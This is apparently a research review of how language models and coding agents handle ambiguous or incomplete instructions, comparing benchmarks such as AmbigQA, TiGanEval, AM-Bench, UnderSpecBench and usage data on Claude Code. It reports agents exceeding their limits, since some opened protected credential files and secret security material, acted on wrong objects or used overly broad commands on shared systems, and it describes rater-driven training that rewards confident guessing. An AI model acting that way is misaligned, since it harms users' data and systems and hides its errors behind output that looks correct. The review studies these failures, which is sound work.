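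| Confidence in the reading | Ask first | Answer at once | Answer at once, if the user can easily correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | −5 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 8 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 9.7 |
| 95% | 8 | 8.5 | 9.85 |

The right-hand column shows the results if the user notices a wrong answer, loses 3 by correcting it and then gets the full 10. In that case, answering at once gives the best result in every row. So a model should be more willing to ask about a drug dose, where a mistake may go unnoticed until it does harm, than about the cast of a film.

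The figure of 8 also assumes that the model asks a good question. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out. At that rate, a question in this example would be worth about 1.2, barely better than guessing, because most questions would use up 2 and leave the model as unsure as before.

A better model may therefore ask less. If its confidence rises from 70% to 95%, and it is right 95% of the time, it should stop asking in this example. But a model that is 95% confident and right only 70% of the time will also stop asking, and its users will get 1 on average instead of 8. Counting questions doesn't distinguish these two models, so the number of questions can't be the sign by itself.

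### How ten older models behaved

In 2020, Sewon Min and colleagues built AmbigQA, a widely used test set for ambiguous questions. They took questions that people had typed into Google, found that more than half had several plausible answers, and rewrote each of those as more specific questions, one for each reading.

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, in three settings. In the first, the model had to answer the question. In the second, it had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the third, a separate model, GPT-5-nano, read the answers and recorded whether each contained a clarifying question, a refusal or a direct answer. They ran the tests both with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

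Without the passages, the models averaged 54% accuracy on clear questions and 46% on ambiguous ones. They still asked for clarification on no more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and all six OpenAI models did so on less than 1%. Refusals were even rarer. The table compares how often the models asked with how often five of them flagged questions when told to judge them, again without passages.

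| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged when judging | Clear questions also flagged | Ambiguous questions it asked about when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing", but the false alarms suggest that the models knew less than the phrase implies. Averaged over the two groups, none of the ten models got more than about 62% right without passages, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 flagged about half of the rewritten questions as ambiguous, although they had been rewritten to remove the ambiguity. A model that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would have asked many unnecessary questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that asked most, did so slightly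 more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

Some of the false alarms may come from errors in the test set. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's lists of readings were often incomplete or wrong, and made a cleaner set of 100 questions for their own work. A question labeled clear in AmbigQA may have a second reading that its annotators missed.

Adding the Wikipedia passages made the models' answers more accurate, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. GPT-4o stopped asking altogether, and when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, it caught 62% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80%. Su and Cardie think the models took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. This matters for any assistant that searches the web before it replies, because finding a good page about one Annie makes it easier to overlook the others.

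When the models correctly flagged a question as unclear, they tended to attribute the problem to two people or things sharing a name, whereas human annotators more often pointed to scope. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Scope was also what the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study most often had to add to their questions, so the models were weakest at spotting an omission that real users often make.

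The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. It is unclear which Claude models were tested, because the paper's text lists 3.5 versions while a table in its appendix lists 4.5 versions from autumn 2025. Su and Cardie also asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions.

### Newer models

In a more recent study, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested what models do by default. They gave AmbigQA questions to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without hinting that the questions were unclear. A simulated user had one reading of each question in mind. The user corrected the model if it answered for a different reading, replied if it asked something relevant, and told it to use its best judgement if it asked something irrelevant.

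Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually answered without first asking what the user meant. Dutta and colleagues call a conversation clean if the model makes no wrong assumption and asks no repeated or irrelevant question. They ran every question once for each of its readings, which turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations. A model that always picked one reading and never asked could therefore keep at most 31% of its conversations clean. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 30.5% clean and GPT-5.4 kept 31.8% clean, so by this measure they did about as well as a model that never asks.

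Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it now repeated a question 1.83 times per conversation, and the average length rose from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Only 25% of its conversations were clean. Sometimes it correctly inferred what the user wanted but asked for confirmation anyway. Other times it kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already cleared up.

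Dutta and colleagues found that better instructions helped. They had a coding assistant go through 600 conversations, look for recurring mistakes and write guidance on when and how precisely to ask. With that guidance, GPT-5.4 had clean conversations 39.5% of the time, at an average of 2.1 turns and with about the same final accuracy. The model itself had not changed, so some of its earlier failures were due to missing instructions rather than inability.

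Answering first was also not clearly a fault in this test. The simulated user corrected every wrong guess immediately and never lost patience, as in the right-hand column of the first table. On AmbigQA, default conversations were shorter than those under the improved guidance. When a patient user asks a trivia question, guessing and being corrected is a reasonable way to find out what they mean.

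Models behave very differently when the test lets them ask. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) used questions about company accounts, such as what Meta's operating income was. For 2023 the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its main segment. At each step a model could search, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or answer. GPT-5 asked in 99% of cases but gave the intended answer in only 20%, compared with 95% when the testers told it which figure the user meant. In a smaller trial of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44% and GPT-5.6 scored 30%, and both did slightly better when they could only search. The models' questions nearly always concerned the right kind of ambiguity, but they were worse at using the replies to find the right figure. The format was probably hard too, since people also scored 30%.

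None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show how the flagship models of late 2026 respond by default to a single unclear question.

### Why training can suppress questions

Companies usually train assistants partly on people's preferences between responses. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how this affected Mistral 7B, a small open model. As training went on, they repeatedly measured how closely the model's use of clarifying questions matched people's in the same conversations. More preference training was associated with a worse match (a correlation of −0.78). An earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate example responses, had no clear effect. They also found that responses containing a question of any kind made up 12% of one popular training set and 18% of another.

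The earlier example helps explain why this happens. Suppose a rater sees only the model's next message. If the model asks a clarifying question, the rater sees the loss of 2 but not the gain of 10 that the question makes possible a turn later. A guess at 70% confidence is worth only 1 on average, but it may look like a full 10 to a rater who can't tell what the user meant. Training on such ratings would push the model to guess, even though asking is worth 8.

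Rating longer stretches of conversation helps, as this explanation predicts. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) based preferences on two turns, so that a question got credit for the answer it led to. Models trained this way did better on question answering than models trained on ordinary one-turn preferences, and could learn when a question was worth asking. *STaR-GATE* (2024) took a related approach, training a model on the questions it asked that made a good final response more likely.

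Test sets can reward guessing too. Most have one official answer per question, so whoever writes the answer to an unclear question has to pick one reading. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators their financial questions and the relevant passages, but not what the user meant. In 66% of cases, the annotators recorded the answer to the more obvious reading as correct. When GPT-4o could search but not ask, it scored 37% when graded on the obvious readings and 12% on the intended ones. A developer who saw only the 37% score would have had little reason to make the model ask.

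This evidence comes from small or older models and does not show how companies train their current flagships. But it does make it hard to interpret when a model doesn't mention ambiguity, because the reason may be unrelated to the model's ability to notice it.

### Computing the choice

Several papers from the autumn of 2026 treat deciding whether to ask as a separate problem from writing a good answer. The most direct is *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Its method, REVOIR, applies the value-of-information rule without training the model further.

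1. The model lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions and imagines how a user with each of those meanings would reply.
3. It updates its weights after each imagined reply and estimates how good its best response would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of the question and the reply, and asks only if the result beats responding now.

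Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions derived from AmbigQA. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, it gave more correct answers than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of those questions are unnecessary because resolving even a large uncertainty may not change the answer. For example, there is no need to ask which country a user lives in if the answer is the same everywhere. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR also met more of the user's hidden preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask questions (56–59% against 44%), while asking about a fifth as many.

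When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They suspect that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. This suggests that stronger reasoning may not automatically bring good judgement about when to ask, though the model was a small one.

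REVOIR has a limitation too, because it looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* notes that a question worth little by itself can still be worth asking if the reply makes a later question useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated users, who are more cooperative than many real ones.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) instead trained models to choose between asking and answering. In their shopping conversations, a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in front of several jackets. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question took off 0.1, so a model should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, asked in 52% of the conversations that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of those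 that did. Most of its questions were offers to put something in the basket or help with something else. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate an ideal questioner. They then froze its weights and added a small chooser. At each turn the frozen model wrote both a question and an answer, and the chooser picked one, learning only from the points it earned. The average rose from 0.938 with imitation alone to 0.940. The gain was larger in conversations where the ideal questioner needed at least three questions. In 56% of those, the chooser stopped at the right time with the right answer, compared with 48% for imitation alone.

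The task was easier because the model received a list of the items the customer could mean. The model never had to notice the ambiguity itself, since a list with one item showed that no question was needed. Over 99% of the chooser's decisions followed the rule to keep asking until only one item remained possible. Still, a small model from 2024 learned to ask at nearly the right moments, so good timing in a familiar setting doesn't require a powerful model.

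### Ambiguity relative to what a model knows

The right choice also depends on which readings of the question a model has available. Tang and colleagues have a model list every plausible answer, write a specific question that would lead to each, and then answer those questions from scratch. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. In the *Jungle Book* example, a model that proposes Scarlett Johansson has to write a question about the 2016 film and then answer it with her name. If no answer passes this test, the model should abstain. If one passes, it should give that answer, and if several pass, it should ask the user which reading they meant.

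This procedure chose between the three responses better than the alternatives in most of the tests. Explaining the rule to the model in words gave little consistent improvement over telling it to ask when a question was ambiguous. But the procedure's advantage in finding the possible readings shrank for GPT-5.5, the strongest model. On the cleaner question set, Tang and colleagues scored each list of answers on both completeness and freedom from errors. GPT-5.5 scored 68.9 out of 100 with the full procedure and 68.5 when asked just once for all plausible answers, which suggests that a model this strong can find many of the readings if asked. An adapted older method scored 77.9.

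By this standard, a model that knows only one *Jungle Book* film behaves correctly when it answers without asking. That answer doesn't help a user who meant the other film. The clarification sign concerns what users want, so a tester should count this as a failure. Tang and colleagues also concede that their definition leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. A model that knows there are two films, but not who was in them, can still usefully ask which one the user means.

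Their results make it harder to predict whether better models will ask more or fewer questions. A model that knows more sees more possible readings of a request, which gives it more reasons to ask, but it may also be better at inferring which reading the user intends and so need to ask less often.

### What silence can mean

A model that answers an unclear question without asking may have missed the ambiguity. It may also have noticed it and correctly judged that the user would rather have an answer, or it may have learned in training that asking lowers its score. GPT-4o's results show how little we can infer when a model doesn't ask. It asked for clarification on 0.5% of the ambiguous questions when Su and Cardie told it to answer, but in 99.4% of cases when Wang and colleagues listed asking among its permitted actions. The two studies also differed in subject matter, but no one could have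 predicted the second figure from the first.

If a model doesn't ask questions, that should therefore barely lower anyone's estimate of what it can do. Testers can learn more by changing one condition at a time. They can ask the model to judge whether questions are clear, and count both the unclear questions it catches and the clear ones it wrongly flags. They can also make mistakes more serious, or easier to correct, and see whether the model asks more questions in the first case and fewer in the second, as it should.

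Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran one test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024. They compared conversations that ended with the model's first answer to conversations in which the user could correct that answer. Questions are less necessary when the user can make corrections. With the REVOIR method, the model asked fewer questions in those conversations, but with every other method they tried, it asked more. Repeating the comparison on a flagship model would give much better evidence about the clarification sign than counting the model's questions.

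## Agents given incomplete instructions

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually paid already and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for will charge people twice.

The example comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, which introduced a test called TiGanEval in October 2026. TiGanEval tests the clarification sign more directly than trivia questions do, because the agent has to turn its reading of the request into finished work. Asking the owner wouldn't help much, since the owner doesn't know about the double charges either. The agent has to read the logs, work out what the owner would want, and build it.

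### What the owner asks for and what the job needs

The stated requirements are what the owner has asked for. They reflect only what the owner knows and may rest on a mistake. The true requirements are what the finished work has to do, and they stay the same throughout the test. The inferred requirements are the agent's working list, which starts from the instruction and can grow as the agent reads files and runs experiments. The shop's owner states that the system should retry after a timeout. One true requirement is to charge each order exactly once, and a careful agent would add this to its inferred requirements after reading the payment records.

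An agent can also learn of a missing requirement by delivering the work and waiting for the owner to complain. TiGanEval measures how often agents discover missing requirements before the owner complains. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software and 24 in research, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. For comparison, the same agent attempts each task with a full specification.

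Each requirement is scored pass or fail, and the work succeeds only if it passes all five. The table gives the results for the eight frontier models in the study. Four small open models mostly failed even with the full specification.

| Model | Success, full specification | Success, partial instruction | Requirements met, partial instruction | Success, partial instruction, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
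| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 69% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 66% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 22% | 69% | 59% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 83% | 19% | 55% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 49% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 5% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% | 3% | 42% | 23% |

With the partial instruction, the models' first-attempt success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from the strict scoring, which requires an agent to meet all five requirements. An agent with an independent 70% chance of meeting each one would meet all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). MiMo-V2.6-Pro's success rate fell from 81% to 28%, but the share of requirements it met fell much less, from 94% to 69%, which is still a serious drop. Strict scoring seems right for a payment system, though, because an agent that meets four of the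 five requirements could still charge a customer twice.

These agents also had help from their prompt, which told them to treat the owner's messages as evidence and warned that the owner might be wrong about causes. When the researchers instead ordered agents to do only what the owner explicitly requested, the share of requirements that the frontier models met on the first attempt fell by 16 to 34 points. So the models can infer a good deal, but the comparison doesn't show how much they would infer by default, because one prompt encouraged inference and the other forbade it.

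### Why complaints and plans did not close the gap

After a failed attempt, a simulated owner described one visible problem, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again. This improved results (see the last column of the table), but no model did as well as it did on its first attempt with the full specification. The frontier models fixed 45% of the reported requirements in the next attempt and another 15% in the one after, leaving 40% still broken.

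Agents usually failed because they didn't infer the general rule from the reported symptom, not because they couldn't write the code. In 84% of the cases that stayed broken, the same model met the requirement when the specification spelled it out. In one task, the owner reports that a program failed to release a network connection after a response ended, but the program must release the connection whether the response finishes, fails or is abandoned halfway. Agents sometimes fixed and tested only the reported case, so their tests didn't catch the mistake.

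The researchers also tried a plan mode, in which the agent can't edit anything until it has investigated and written a plan. With plan mode, GPT-5.6 Luna completed the same number of tasks as without it, Kimi K3 completed three fewer, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed two fewer. These differences are too small to show that planning hurts, but there is no sign that it helps. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

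An audit examined 100 failed attempts, including some by the small models. In 25, the agent made up a rule in place of one that the project documented, and stuck to it. In another 21, the agent replayed past events but changed nothing, even though the output showed the violation. These agents had the evidence but failed to use it, which is a different problem from not knowing where to look.

With the partial instruction, the frontier models kept 56–81% of their full-specification score on software tasks but only 30–66% on research tasks. A missed software requirement tends to make something fail when the agent runs it, but a badly chosen range or a forgotten control in an experiment produces no error message.

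### How often real instructions are incomplete

TiGanEval's owners are artificial, so *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* also examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. Users sent an average of 17 messages per session. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something important that came up later.

Human annotators then reviewed the useful requirements that users added in those sessions, and judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them from what the session had already shown. Some of these inferences depended on errors and results that appeared only after the work had begun, so even a perfect agent could not have made them all at the start. An agent could not reasonably have inferred the remaining requirements, so even one that read every file and error message would still have to ask the user some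 questions or wait to be corrected.

### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-Bench* (October 2026) measured the effects of different gaps in instructions. It took 48 office and computing tasks with complete instructions and made six worse versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is what the agent needs to find the right inputs and tools, and a constraint is a limit on what the agent may do.

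The experiment tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, context and permissions. Each task had seven versions, and every combination of model, harness and task version was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Automatic checkers scored completion and compliance separately, and an agent needed both to succeed. An agent completes a task if it takes the required steps and produces the right output. It complies if it breaks none of the limits in the complete instructions, including any left out of the version it received.

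| What is wrong with the instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Agent asked a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
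| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

A missing goal stops the work because the agent doesn't know what to produce. In one task the user wants the number of lines in a file, but the missing-goal version only names the file and lists some restrictions. In 80% of missing-goal runs, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a limit. That is a failure, but a fairly safe one, since the user can see that there is no result. (Stopping is not the same as asking. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness, 112 of its missing-goal runs ended this way, and it had asked a question in only 55 of them.)

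Missing context mostly led agents to waste effort. They used about 62% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) than with complete instructions, probably because they were searching for sources and comparing them. They still succeeded only about 24% of the time.

An agent missing a constraint still has everything it needs to finish the task. In another task, the user wants three possible times for a customer meeting and a draft invitation, and the complete instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files. Without that ban, the agent can find the meeting times just as easily, but no instruction stops it from opening the files. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions.

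Users would have trouble noticing such mistakes, because the finished work can look the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on website traffic twelve times, six with complete instructions and six with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, yet in at least two of the runs with the ambiguous constraint, the agent had opened secret security material. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is "usually right", since users who judge only the report will miss this kind of mistake.

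The 0% success rate for missing constraints is less damning than it looks. In the meeting task, that version drops the ban and invites the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also removes the warning that one of the files contains credentials, so the agent can't know this before opening it. Few human assistants would have done better. The ambiguous version is fairer because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material, and agents still broke a limit in more than half of those runs. But its tool descriptions also made the protected files sound necessary for the task. These results are good evidence that agents don't infer unwritten limits, but weaker evidence that they should have been able to.

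### What answers could have recovered

Agents in *AM-Bench* could ask questions, but nobody replied. *AM-Bench* estimated how much replies would have helped by assigning each run in which the agent asked a question the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. All other runs kept their actual results.

When the goal is missing, this raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint is missing, it raises success only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents asked in just 4.9% of those runs. Both estimates are generous because they assume that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. They also don't account for any constraint the agent broke before asking.

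Agents therefore asked least about the gaps whose consequences are hardest to see. This makes some sense, because an agent with no goal has an obvious reason to ask, while an agent with no stated limit can always take another step. But teaching agents to ask when they get stuck would not fix most of the constraint failures.

How often agents asked for clarification also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With incomplete instructions, agents asked in 27% of runs in NullClaw and in 9–11% of runs in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. Anyone claiming that a model has started to clarify requests would therefore have to specify the harness.

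### Acting on the wrong thing

In some of these runs the agent could hardly have known better, so a fairer test of judgement is one in which it can see several things the user might mean. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces such a test, UnderSpecBench. It covers 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code project, restarting a service or silencing an alert. The jobs are based on documented incidents, known security flaws and the behaviour of real tools.

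Each job comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly the user describes the action, how precisely the user names the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. The tests paired three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4) with three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) in five combinations. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

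Depending on the combination, agents acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted at all. The main cause was vaguely named objects. When the user named the object exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should. When the user used a phrase like "the old one", which matched several objects, only 9% met that standard, and 75% were on a wrong object.

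The 9% figure is close to what the design guarantees, because an agent that picks among several equally plausible objects will usually be wrong. How often agents chose to act is a better measure of their judgement. They acted in about 71% of runs when the object was clear and still acted in about 60% when it was vaguest.

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage from a mistake would stay contained and in 64% when it would spread. Contrary to the value-of-information rule, these agents responded to a gap in the wording but hardly at all to the stakes.

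Agents also overreached, for example by using a broader command than the job needed. They did this most often on systems that many services share. The rate was 60% for jobs that control deployment and traffic, compared with 14–38% for jobs that change a single object such as a branch or a file. Changing a shared setting can easily affect services other than the one the user named, even if the agent understood which one the user meant.

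Still, some agents asked fairly often. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, asked a question in 38–45% of all runs, and more often when the object was vaguer. DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in its maker's harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it.

### When in a task to ask

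A question that would have been useful at the start may come too late to help. Suppose an agent spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026), a study by researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, gives this example and proposes an upper limit on the value of a late answer. If 40% of the steps so far depend on the missing fact, learning it now is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start.

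The researchers tested the idea on 84 tasks from LHAW, a collection of 285 long tasks from which its makers had removed a goal, an input, a constraint or some background knowledge. Without waiting for the agent to ask, the researchers supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with full instructions.

On a set of short tasks with software tools, the timing of missing information mattered most when that information was the goal. Agents succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time when they learned the goal after a tenth of the work, 50% after three tenths and 39% after seven tenths, compared with 40% when they never learned it. The benefit of learning missing inputs, such as which data source to use, declined more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of them by looking around.

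These results come from 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. According to the abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but this doesn't hold for all the tasks. In code repair, agents that learned the goal after nine tenths of the work still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. It's better for agents to ask about the goal early, but asking late can still help.

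Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude's questions were better.

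### Do good coders clarify well?

The sign adds much to ordinary coding tests only if clarifying and coding are separate skills. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that they are, and that models such as GPT-5-Coder write excellent code but often lack the skills of an efficient partner. The researchers made three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical details or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They then instructed eleven coding agents to ask questions, so the test measures how well agents ask rather than whether they choose to.

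The results don't fit the argument very well. GPT-5-Coder, a strong coder, was also good at clarifying, and came first on four of the five measures. Over a whole conversation, it recovered 95% of the missing technical details and needed the fewest turns. Its one weakness was working out the user's overall aim in conversation, where it scored 53% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%.

The harness seems to matter here too. GPT-5 recovered 75% of the missing details in OpenAI's Codex and 40% in another coding tool, Aider.

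The newer tests give conflicting results on whether models that do better with complete instructions also do better with incomplete ones. In TiGanEval, the three GPT-5.6 models had the lowest success with the full specification and also did worst with the partial instruction, where GLM-5.3-Flash tied with the best of them. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did best with complete instructions but fell to fourth and fifth of the five models when something was unclear. The results differ possibly because TiGanEval rewards investigation, which a good engineer does anyway, while only the user can fill many of the gaps in *AM-Bench*. Coding skill would then help models infer missing details but not help much with asking for them. The two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

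### Objections to the tests

Several of these studies use simulated users. In TiGanEval, GPT-5.6 Terra played the owner. The researchers had it rewrite 30 of its messages five times each and found that 96% of the new versions contained only what the owner could have known, so the simulation seems consistent. But a real owner might get annoyed by the third failed attempt, or might mention an important fact unprompted. The simulations also allow only one right answer. A real person who asks for "a suitable summary" may be happy with any of several versions, so the tests probably count some acceptable work as failure.

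A more serious worry is that nobody could have guessed the hidden requirements. This objection is strong against the missing-constraint results in *AM-Bench* but weaker against TiGanEval, because human reviewers checked that the evidence in each project was enough to work out every requirement and left only one correct behaviour. But the reviewers knew what they were looking for, which makes clues seem more obvious. Scores for skilled engineers working from the same partial instructions would be a useful comparison. People also did poorly on Wang and colleagues' financial questions, so a model's low score doesn't prove that a person would do better.

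The time limit explains little of the gap in success between complete instructions and ambiguous context. *AM-Bench* stopped each run after five minutes, which is short for an agent. Leaving out the runs that hit the limit raises success from 76.5% to 79.2% with complete instructions and from 27.8% to 30.8% with ambiguous context, so the gap stays almost the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs with incomplete instructions, so its ranking is less reliable.

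The choice of models is a bigger limitation. TiGanEval and *AM-Bench* tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the models in the other three studies are older or smaller. PersonaCUABench included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the average score of its nine models still fell by more than a third when simulated people put the requests in their own words. Its tasks are different, though, so the size of the drop isn't comparable.

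### Which parts of the sign agents had shown by late 2026

Models came closest to being "usually right" when acting on a correct reading of what the user wanted. Given full specifications, the frontier models in TiGanEval met every requirement in 61–83% of tasks, enough to satisfy a lenient version of that standard. The result doesn't extend to jobs on shared systems, where agents often did too much even when they had the right object.

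Agents noticed some gaps in their instructions. They often stopped when the goal was missing, and even a small model asked more questions when a name matched several objects. They were much worse at noticing an unstated limit, since the task looks complete without it, so users who forget to mention a limit can't count on the agent to ask about it.

The agents in these studies chose poorly between asking users what they wanted and inferring it. They did not reliably ask more when a mistake could do more damage, or ask about the goal before doing much of the work. Running the same model in a different harness could change how often it asked by a factor of ten or more.

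Agents usually failed to work out what an incomplete instruction meant. The best model in TiGanEval met all five requirements on its first attempt in 28% of tasks, even with a prompt that told it to look beyond the owner's words. Success also varied between runs of the same task. In *AM-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three runs on 40% of the incomplete tasks, but in all three on only 11%.

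On this evidence, the models tested in these studies had not shown the clarification sign by October 2026. Good evidence of the sign would be a model that kept most of its success rate when given partial instead of full instructions, in several ordinary harnesses and without a special prompt.

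## How often Claude Code stops to ask, and how often people check it

In controlled tests, the user is often simulated, and sometimes nobody answers the agent. Real users answer its questions, and they can also stop it partway through or review its work. Anthropic can observe this in Claude Code, its agent that edits files and runs commands for software developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026.

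### Questions and interruptions

The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but in the API it can analyse only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an email. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude read and sorted them. The researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

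In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. People interrupted it more often too, but the agent's questions increased faster.

Accounts of the study use "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. In Anthropic's main text and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a list of the study's major findings in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which Kostov posted to a forum for investment professionals, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as people interrupted on the most complex tasks. Both can be true because they use different baselines.

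Claude asks more on harder tasks, which fits the value-of-information rule if those tasks leave more room for a wrong guess. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals. Claude grouped the reasons using data from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

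| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
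| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

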